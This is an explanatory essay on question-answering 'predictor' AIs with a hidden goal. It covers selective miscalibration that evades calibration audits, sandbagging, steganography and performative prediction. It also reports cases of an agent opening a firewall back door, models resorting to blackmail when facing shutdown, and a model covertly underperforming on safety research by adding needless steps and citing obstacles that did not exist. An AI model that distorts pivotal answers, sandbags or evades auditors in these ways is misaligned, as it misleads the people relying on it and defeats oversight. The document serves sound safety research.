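# How an AI predictor with a hidden goal could do harm through its answers alone

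## How could a system that only answers questions do harm?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that only answers questions. Restricting a very capable AI in this way is one of the older proposals for making it safe, since it limits what the system can do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Much of the early worry was that an oracle might escape by tricking or bribing its keepers into giving it more control. But an oracle could also do harm without escaping, by giving answers that hurt people when they act on them.

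A predictor is an AI system whose only outputs are answers, probabilities and explanations. Interest in building one has revived partly because the leading AI companies have moved towards agents that plan and act on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is now trying to build it.

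### The Scientist AI

The design starts with the training data. Ordinary text mixes facts with claims people made for their own reasons, and a system that learns to continue such text picks up those reasons along with the facts. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which rewrites a claim as a record of who made it and when. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The second can be true even if Newton had no apple. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, a model trained on the raw text would repeat the claim, while a model trained on the contextualised text would mostly learn about the people who make it.

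The predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, the degree of belief that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data. The predictor can answer easy questions directly. For harder ones, a component called the explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, and the predictor judges how likely each is and averages over them to reach its answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify far more confidence than a direct guess. The user can see the proposed statements as well as the final probability.

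A deployment layer of ordinary code decides which of the predictor's outputs to release. It includes a guardrail that withholds an answer or blocks an action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. The code compares the estimated probability of a specified harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't, and returns no prediction when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The predictor supplies these estimates as well as the answer, so the system doesn't need a separate risk estimator, but the guardrail may be unreliable if the predictor is dishonest.

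Much of this is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues define contextualisation by a set of requirements but do not give a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with much left to do.

### The assumption of a hidden goal

Earlier oracle proposals were mostly plans to contain a finished superintelligence. LawZero instead wants to build a predictor that never acquires preferences. It hopes to do this through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue formally that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. This section considers what could happen if it did.

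A hidden goal is a preference about how the world turns out that a predictor acquired in training without its developers' knowledge. We assume the predictor has such a goal to see what would follow, and we don't claim that any existing predictor has one. Safety researchers make a similar assumption when they run control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would prevent harm if the model were trying to cause it.

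The closest evidence comes from systems that do more than answer questions. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* collects cases in which language models behaved as though they had goals that nobody gave them. Researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had opened a back door in the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In an Anthropic experiment, models controlling a fictitious company's email account resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. LawZero blames two stages of training: learning to imitate text by people who have goals, and then reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards behaving as a coherent agent.

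These cases make it plausible that training can produce goal-like behaviour that nobody asked for, but they don't show that this happens in a system that only learned to estimate probabilities. All of them involve language models, several of which had tools and tasks to complete, and LawZero concedes that parts of the experiments were contrived. The Scientist AI is also designed to avoid the kind of training that LawZero blames for this behaviour. The assumption of a hidden goal still seems worth making, because the designers don't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues list as a remaining concern an optimiser hidden in the predictor's weights that gives mostly coherent explanations but biases the answers on which safety depends.

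### From an answer to a harm

A hidden goal can do harm through a predictor's answers only if three things happen. The predictor gives an answer that departs from the honest forecast, or picks one among several honest ones. A person or another system then relies on that answer, and what they do as a result serves the hidden goal. A channel is a route by which the content of an answer changes what people or other systems do, and every channel requires all three steps. A false forecast does no harm of this kind if nobody reads it, or if what people do in response doesn't serve the goal.

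The honest forecast is the probability the predictor would give if it ignored the effects of its answer. Usually there is only one, but sometimes there are more because publishing the forecast affects the event. For example, depositors might panic if told their bank has an 80% chance of failing but stay calm if told 2%, so either figure could turn out right. The predictor could then steer events by choosing between the two, without ever giving a figure that proves wrong.

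Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and they argue that removing any one of these substantially reduces the risk. A predictor has very few affordances, but the effect of its answers depends on who acts on them. If a ministry follows a forecast without question, the predictor in effect gains the ministry's affordances for that one decision.

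Many bad outcomes involving a predictor fall outside the chain. A predictor with too little data may underestimate a risk, and people may die as a result. This is honest error, and such errors are not coordinated with one another. Someone may also use an honest answer to hurt others, which is misuse and serves that person's own goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude both cases from their safety argument.

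Influence is harder to exclude, because informing people nearly always changes what they do. A storm warning, for example, empties the beach. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a more striking case, in which a defender learns enough from an oracle's advice to sabotage the attacker first, so that the two swap roles. This can happen even if the oracle favours neither side. A predictor is steering people, not just informing them, if its answer would have been different had it preferred a different outcome. Bengio and colleagues build this into their definition of honesty, under which the assumptions, the type of model and the data fix the predictor's outputs, and preferences about an answer's effects make no difference. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong, and it can correctly forecast what its own answer will lead to, as long as that isn't why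 it gives the answer.

### How far people already rely on AI forecasts

People's reliance on the predictor is the easiest step in the chain to imagine. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and that a cup with a four-month horizon doesn't test forecasts over years.

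How good these systems are is still disputed. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were much better than most. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with the caveat that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the point is fair, and the institute plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

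The danger from a hidden goal depends less on a predictor's ranking than on whether people act on its forecasts, and some people do. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting startup Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use its system when making trading decisions. Mantic has also worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the probabilities and reasoning of three commercial systems alongside those of human experts. Lower prices will probably increase reliance on AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

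Looser forms of reliance on AI advice are more widespread. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that an act of the British parliament contains text from a language model and that officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings, though most of his interviewees asked not to be named. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which discusses people who ask language models personal questions, warns that overconfident answers lead to overreliance, and that when many people defer to a few systems, the providers of those systems gain disproportionate influence. Such concentration would also multiply the effect of a hidden goal, because a single predictor could skew its answers to everyone who asked it.

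AI forecasters are weaker on the conditional questions that policy depends on, such as what will happen to an outcome if the government adopts a measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still ranked them below top superforecasters. Today's AI forecasters are mostly language models with search tools and a program that guides their research. They show that people will act on a machine's probabilities, but they are not the kind of predictor LawZero has in mind.

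### Calibration, scores and pivotal questions

One probability usually isn't enough to show whether a forecaster was honest. A 70% forecast may have been a good one even if the event didn't happen. So people judge forecasters over many questions, and the most familiar measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a weather service gave a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rained on about seventy of them, the service is calibrated at that level. But a service can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a service that announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

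A proper scoring rule asks for more. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which honesty gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common one charges the forecaster the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and considers stating some other probability *q*. The expected penalty is

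0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

and it is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.7. Stating 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and so does stating 50%. Exaggeration and timidity both cost something, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should state the honest number. The proviso matters, though. Someone who could make it rain would do better to announce 100% and then make it rain.

A score of this kind depends on how far a forecast is from the result, not on what anyone did with the forecast. This matters for pivotal questions, whose answers decide what someone does. Suppose a health ministry will order extra vaccine if the chance of a severe flu season is at least 20%, and the honest forecast is 30%. A false answer of 22% would change nothing, but an answer of 15% would cancel the order. Whether a question is pivotal depends on the person asking it, and a predictor that models people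 well might work out where the threshold lies.

### Five channels

An ordinary forecast already gives a predictor most of what it would need to pursue a hidden goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the author asks FutureSearch's system how likely it is that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, a question prompted by a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. After five minutes the system gives 7%, with reasons ranging from the 200-odd viruses that cause colds to the lack of routine surveillance that could measure success. There is no sign that anything was wrong with this answer. But if a predictor with a hidden goal answered the same question for a donor deciding whether to fund the project, it could choose its number and reasons to sway the decision.

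The predictor could give the donor a false probability. Giving false probabilities on a few pivotal questions and honest ones on the rest is called selective miscalibration. If the donor's scientists asked for promising approaches, the predictor could leave out the best one it knew, which would be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Its reasons could each be true, yet the selection could lead a reader to the wrong decision. Announcing the forecast could also change the outcome, since a published 7% might scare off the money that the project needs to succeed. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is a performative prediction. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, the predictor could also use details that mean nothing to the donor to send a message to another AI system. Hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary is called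 steganography.

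## Can a forecaster be accurate on average and wrong where it matters?

Tests of forecasters usually average over many questions, but a decision may depend on a single answer. A predictor can therefore be miscalibrated on a few important questions (selective miscalibration) while losing very little overall accuracy.

### Five questions in ten thousand

Suppose a public health agency asks a predictor 10,000 yes-or-no questions over several years. Most have low stakes. Five are about whether a disease will break out in some region, and the agency will run an emergency vaccination campaign there if the risk is at least 20%. The honest forecast is 30% in all five cases. The predictor has a hidden goal that the campaigns would set back, so it answers 10% each time, and the agency runs no campaigns.

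The squared penalty in the earlier rain example is called the Brier score. If the honest probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty rises by (*p* − *q*)². A forecast of 10% in place of 30% therefore costs 0.04. Over all the questions, the mean penalty rises by

5 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.00002

Luck alone shifts the mean score by far more than this. If every question had a 20% probability of a yes, the typical shift would be about 0.0024, or 120 times as much.

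Counting events doesn't help the auditor either. The five honest forecasts imply 1.5 outbreaks on average and the false ones imply 0.5, a difference of one outbreak. Suppose the outcomes are independent and have an average variance of 0.16, which is the variance of an event with a 20% chance. The total number of yes outcomes across 10,000 forecasts then has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.16) = 40, so one extra outbreak would be too small to notice. The predictor would have to lower about 400 forecasts by 20 percentage points each before the expected discrepancy reached two standard deviations.

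A more careful auditor might look only at the questions that received a forecast of 10%. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, including the five with false forecasts. The auditor expects 100 events, and the true average is 101, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The auditor still can't detect the distortion, although five regions went without a campaign.

### When the auditor knows where to look

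An auditor given a list of the five pivotal questions might raise the alarm if at least three of the five outbreaks happen. If 10% were the right figure, this would occur less than 1% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But at the true risk of 30%, it would occur only about 16% of the time, so the auditor would miss the distortion in roughly five cases out of six. Lowering the threshold to two outbreaks would catch the distortion 47% of the time, but would also set off the alarm 8% of the time when the predictor was honest.

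More cases help a great deal, as this table shows for the same false answer of 10% and the same true risk of 30%.

| Pivotal questions on the list | Events the forecasts imply | Events to expect in fact | Alarm | False alarms | Distortion caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 or more | 0.9% | 16% |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 7 or more | 0.2% | 39% |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 11 or more | 0.9% | 92% |

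False answers to fifty pivotal questions are easy to detect if we know which questions those are. If we don't, the same fifty answers produce ten extra events among 10,000 questions, which is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Detection therefore depends more on knowing which questions are pivotal than on having many of them.

The predictor has a similar problem, since it can't be selective unless it can tell which questions are pivotal, and it has only each question's wording and context to go on. If an agency kept its 20% threshold secret, the predictor would probably find it harder to distort its answers effectively, because it would have to guess how low an answer must be to prevent a campaign.

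This counting requires waiting for outcomes. A forecast about next winter's flu resolves within months, and an agency that asks about flu every year can slowly build a record. A forecast that a dam will stand for thirty years may mislead the people deciding whether to repair it long before anyone can check the forecast. For some rare disasters, there may never be fifty comparable cases. And if a forecast leads people to prevent the event, the outcome no longer shows whether the forecast was right.

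### The best distortion a calibration test allows

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how far a forecaster with its own interests can steer a decision while staying within a fixed limit on calibration error. In their model, the forecaster, called the principal, knows the true probability in each case and issues a prediction. An agent sees only the prediction and chooses the action that would be best if it were correct. The calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and how often events given that probability happen. The principal may distort its predictions however it likes, as long as this average stays within the limit.

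Even a predictor with no calibration error can mislead. Feng and Tang describe two equally common kinds of case, one with a 30% chance of the event and the other with 90%. A predictor that gives 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives the true figure for each. The agency's predictor could likewise pair each region at 30% risk with one at 5% and give 17.5% for both. The average is right, so a calibration test finds no error, but both answers fall below the threshold and neither region gets a campaign. The Brier score does penalize these answers, but five such pairs would raise the mean penalty over 10,000 questions by only about 0.000016.

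A larger budget lets the principal mislead in more cases. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and the principal always wants it to act. The principal's best strategy is to report the least likely cases honestly and give all the others exactly the threshold probability at which the agent will act. This concentrates the distortion where it changes a decision. The principal raises cases to the threshold, starting with those just below it, until the budget runs out. Lowering the cases that were truly above the threshold offsets some of the error from raising the others.

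Feng and Tang also give an algorithm that finds the exact optimum efficiently, so a capable system would have little trouble with the calculation. They construct a case in which a looser budget leaves the agent better off, so a stricter calibration requirement does not always protect the person relying on the forecasts. However, their principal has an unusually easy job, because it knows every true probability and the agent never asks how it arrived at its figures.

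Someone who expects the distortion may be able to correct for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider a reporter that earns one reward for accuracy and another if its report wins approval for some action. The reporter chooses its report *r* to maximise

γ*q*(*r*) − β*D*(*p*, *r*)

where *p* is its honest probability, *q*(*r*) is the chance of approval, and *D* is the expected score it gives up by misreporting. Under the Brier score, *D* is (*p* − *r*)². The weights γ and β measure how much the reporter values approval and accuracy. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, unless the prize for approval is too large, the rule that best separates good proposals from bad ones also makes misreporting worthwhile. But this distortion is predictable, and moving the bar for approval can cancel its effect.

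In the agency's case, the predictor's goal is to prevent action, so the agency has to lower its bar. Suppose the predictor would give up at most 0.01 of expected Brier score to stop a campaign. It can then shade its answer by up to 10 points, because 0.10² = 0.01. If the agency now acts on any forecast of 10% or more, a predictor whose honest forecast is above 20% would have to shade by more than 10 points to stop a campaign, which would lose more score than it would accept. If its honest forecast is below 20%, it can push its answer under the new bar, but the agency is right not to act in those cases, so its decisions are correct even though some of the forecasts are false.

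This remedy requires the agency to know which way the predictor is biased and how much accuracy it would sacrifice, but the agency would know neither if the predictor's goal were hidden. The predictor may also face no penalty for a bad score once its training is over, and then no bar would work. Lovén and Tarkoma's result has the same limit, because no suitable bar exists if the reporter values the decision more than the largest accuracy penalty it could suffer.

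### A language model that profits from being trusted

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether a language model would report false confidence when it had something to gain. In the setup, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a fee to attempt it, which is less of a burden but may fail. The agent privately knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it can report either. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

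In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user, minus 0.5 for her effort if she does it herself. Delegating carries a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. She gains by delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or whether it is able enough to find most tasks easy. She revises both beliefs as the game goes on, but she sees how well the agent performs only when she delegates.

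The theory covers two rounds and looks for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believes every report, she blames bad luck when the agent claims high confidence and fails, since even an honest agent fails on some easy tasks. A strategic agent can therefore bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose the user's trust, it bluffs on every hard task only when it cares enough about the immediate fee, and otherwise bluffs some of the time.

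The agent can also have a motive to report too little confidence. If the user rejects the agent, she never finds out how it would have done, so a low report protects it from a visible failure. In equilibrium, this helps the agent only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which can happen only if she thinks most agents are dishonest. A predictor might have a similar motive if its answer affected whether anyone checked the outcome. For example, an agency told that a region is safe may stop testing people there and miss the outbreak that would have shown the forecast was wrong.

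Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own abilities. They collected about 4,000 reports, varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the immediate fee. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and other prompt wordings raised this to as much as 86%. It under-reported on only 1–3% of easy tasks, too few to test the theory's prediction about hiding outcomes.

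The model bluffed less often than it should have to maximise its payoff. In situations where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on about 72%. Its stated expectations suggest this was because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

A second experiment, which involved no user, gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its own chance of being right. When asked plainly, the model reported an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% of the questions correctly. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% while its accuracy fell to 67%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Arghal and colleagues could not explain the drop in accuracy.

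They then calculated how much a user would lose over two rounds by relying on the reports in the first experiment, assuming that a strategic agent always bluffs in the second round. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Lost information accounts for 71% of that loss, and she could not recover it even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because the same report can come from an easy task or a hard one.

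These results don't carry over easily to a predictor trained for accuracy. The prompt described the model as strategic, set out its payoffs and included an instruction to maximise them. The experiment shows that a language model given such an incentive will often state a probability it has been told is wrong. It doesn't show that accuracy training would produce the incentive, or that a model could distort a few pivotal answers while answering thousands of others honestly. Bluffing on more than half of the hard tasks is also much easier to detect than five false answers in 10,000.

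### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists have long known that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can always choose data that make it badly calibrated, for instance by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise. But if the forecaster may randomise, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does. Roughly speaking, it tracks its past errors and randomises between neighbouring probabilities so that new errors tend to cancel old ones.

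Calibrated forecasts may therefore be as useless as the earlier weather service's daily 30%, but a proper scoring rule can show this. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% and one who says 50% every day are equally well calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively, where lower is better.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that ignorant but strategic forecasters can pass many other tests that are unlikely to reject correct forecasts. There are tests they can't pass, but these have to use predictions that are conditional on data nobody has yet observed, and a forecaster that gives only the next day's probability never supplies such predictions. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) instead assumes that the order of the outcomes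 carries no information, and constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

A test might still expose a predictor with a hidden goal, despite these theorems. They concern a forecaster that has no knowledge of the events and whose only goal is to pass, while a selectively miscalibrated predictor has an honest forecast and the goal of changing a decision. Randomising its answers to keep a good record wouldn't necessarily move any of them across the agency's threshold. The method in Foster and Vohra's proof also needs a steady supply of past outcomes, which a predictor doesn't have if all its questions are about events years away.

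The theorems show that a good calibration record doesn't prove knowledge, let alone honesty. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payoff depends on the outcome, and finds conditions under which informed experts accept it and charlatans refuse. Screening out ignorance wouldn't ensure honesty, though, because a predictor with a hidden goal could be the best-informed expert available.

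### Calibration within groups

Testing calibration within smaller groups leaves a forecaster less room to be miscalibrated selectively. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. They were concerned about discrimination, such as a lender's algorithm giving everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate could be right on average but unfair to those who would repay. Multicalibration rules this out if a simple calculation on the available data can identify the creditworthy members.

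For the health agency, the groups might be questions about one disease, or questions on which a particular office was about to spend money. An auditor wouldn't need an exact list of the pivotal questions if one group contained most of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to adjust an existing predictor to meet the requirement without losing accuracy. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the full version becomes impractical with more than a few classes, but yes-or-no forecasts have only two.

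The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and that the chosen calculations can identify. Five questions with nothing in common except their effect on a decision may not form such a group. Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. If the auditor checked 1,000 separate groups of five questions and raised an alarm whenever three or more of the events in a group happened, an honest predictor would set off about nine alarms. Requiring four events would reduce this to about one alarm in every two audits, but would catch a distorted group only 3% of the time. With groups of fifty, the auditor could require fourteen events, which would catch about two thirds of distorted groups and produce even fewer false alarms.

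### Consistency between related questions

Other checks don't have to wait for outcomes. Probabilities must obey certain rules, so an auditor can ask related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that a new strain will dominate this winter, and a 50% chance of an outbreak if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance must then be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

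If the predictor gives 10% when the agency asks about the outbreak directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. The agency can ask the conditional questions today, and they resemble the predictions that Olszewski and Sandroni found a hard test must use.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this idea on a large scale. Its benchmark contains 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, so researchers could test them years before anyone knew the answers. The paper also describes a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the checks it was built to satisfy, but not on other checks, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

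Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy and doesn't establish honesty. A predictor could also falsify its answers about the new strain so that they all agreed on 10%. This would be harder to keep up as the auditor asked more questions, especially if some of the answers could soon be checked. An inconsistent predictor may also be honest. If ordinary mistakes cause many contradictions, the few that come from a hidden goal will be hard to pick out.

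### Comparison with other forecasters

The agency could also compare the predictor with other forecasters through cross-calibration, a test that groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received. For example, an auditor could take all the questions where the predictor gave 10% and a rival gave 30%, and count how many of the events happened. Disagreement between the forecasters would help the auditor find suspicious questions, even if nobody had listed the pivotal ones in advance.

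Theoretical results on comparing forecasters are encouraging when one of them is well informed. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes earlier work showing that a true expert is sure to pass cross-calibration, while an ignorant rival can pass only in a set of cases that is "small" in a technical sense. In a related result, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports that when an informed forecaster is compared with an uninformed one, either the comparison identifies the informed one or their forecasts are close. Relying on the wrong forecaster does less damage when the forecasts are close, although even a small difference matters near a threshold.

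A predictor with a hidden goal might know more than any of its rivals, in which case most disagreements would come from the rivals' mistakes. Suppose it gives 10% on 200 questions where a rival gives 30%, and it is honest on 195 of them, while the rival is right on the other five. An auditor would expect 20 events if every forecast were honest and 21 with the five false ones. The standard deviation is about four, so the extra event would go unnoticed and the comparison would make the predictor look trustworthy. The check also requires independent rivals, since two systems that shared a distortion would agree with each other. How likely they are to share one depends on their training.

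Unlike an outside auditor, the agency knows which answers it is about to act on. Human superforecasters are too expensive to check all 10,000 answers, but having them check five might cost far less than an outbreak. A second forecast of 30% wouldn't prove that the predictor had a hidden goal, but it would give the agency a reason to find out why the two forecasts differed before cancelling a campaign.

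## Could it hold back research answers it knows?

A researcher looking for ideas often can't check a predictor's answers against a later count, as a health agency can with outbreaks. Suppose a safety researcher wants a reliable way to tell when AI systems are lying and has money to try one of four approaches. She asks a predictor how likely each is to work. Its honest forecast is 40% for one approach and 10% for each of the other three. If the predictor has a hidden goal that a good lie detector would set back, it has a motive to sandbag, which means deliberately giving a worse answer than it could.

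The predictor could give a weaker answer than it is capable of, perhaps by comparing the approaches on textbook arguments and leaving out the one consideration that distinguishes the best. It could also feign uncertainty by saying that all four have about the same chance. The aim here is to keep the researcher from the answer, though a predictor might also understate its confidence to avoid being checked. Or it could decline to answer. In LawZero's design, it could do this by exaggerating the risk estimate it gives the guardrail, which would make the refusal look like caution.

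### Why research questions are the hard case

Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, a model's true ability may be unknown. Unlike an examiner, who can at least see which answers are wrong, a researcher asking an open question has no answer key. If the predictor leaves out an idea, its answer looks the same as one from a predictor that never had the idea.

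Waiting for results doesn't help much either. If she spends a year on one of the 10% approaches and it fails, an honest forecast would have led her to expect that. The best approach goes untried, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Even if someone discovers it later, the predictor's failure to recommend it will seem unremarkable, because the human experts missed it too.

The wording of a refusal may not reveal whether a predictor knows the answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 "I don't know" replies from models trained to give them when a wrong answer carried a penalty. The replies that avoided a mistake read much like the replies to questions that less cautious models often got right. These models had no known motive to hide anything, so refusals from a predictor that did have one could be hard to tell apart from theirs.

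In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that hides a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back on safety work whose results are hard to check. The second case is the researcher's problem, but experiments on sandbagging still tend to use questions with known answers. For example, the main experiments in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) use 48 sandbagging models and only multiple-choice science questions.

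### A model that did less on safety research

The closest real case became public on 4 November 2026, when OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had been quietly doing less than it could on safety research. Staff had noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, one researcher made no progress with Astra for several days, then progressed quickly with a different model.

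OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in each pair were technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

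Open refusals explain little of the gap. Without them, it was still 5 points, and it was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs where Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a passing ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (quoted by thezvi) that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

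Astra is an agent, excessive caution isn't a hidden goal, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which the Scientist AI is meant to avoid. But the case shows that a model can do worse on research without refusing and usually without recording a decision to do so. In earlier safety documentation quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

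Tests on earlier models were more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The models often openly refused to help with some kinds of safety research, but the tests gave initial evidence that a preview version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did not tend to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

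### Two sandbaggers among five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether investigators could identify a sandbagging model if they knew there might be one. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

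The tests covered reasoning, programming, cybersecurity, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its performance, so the red team could show that the ability was still there. The blue team didn't have the passwords, but it could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest. The red team also gave some models odd habits to draw suspicion. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

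| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperformed only on cybersecurity | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

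In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. It read transcripts for suspicious mistakes, but Cedar's looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. It tried different prompts to see whether any would improve a model's score, but even irrelevant ones could help the honest models as much as the sandbaggers. It also used probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them. It got one of the five models right and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

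The game was harder than some real audits would be. The red team had designed its honest models to look as if they were sandbagging, and the rules encouraged the blue team to state extreme probabilities. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. But Yew was just a copy of the honest comparison model with some inactive layers added, and the blue team still found it suspicious because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better. A researcher who overestimated her predictor's ability could wrongly suspect it for the same reason.

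### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single example of a stronger model solving a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, beyond the level the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity tasks, but Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the improvement would have exaggerated how much Oak was hiding.

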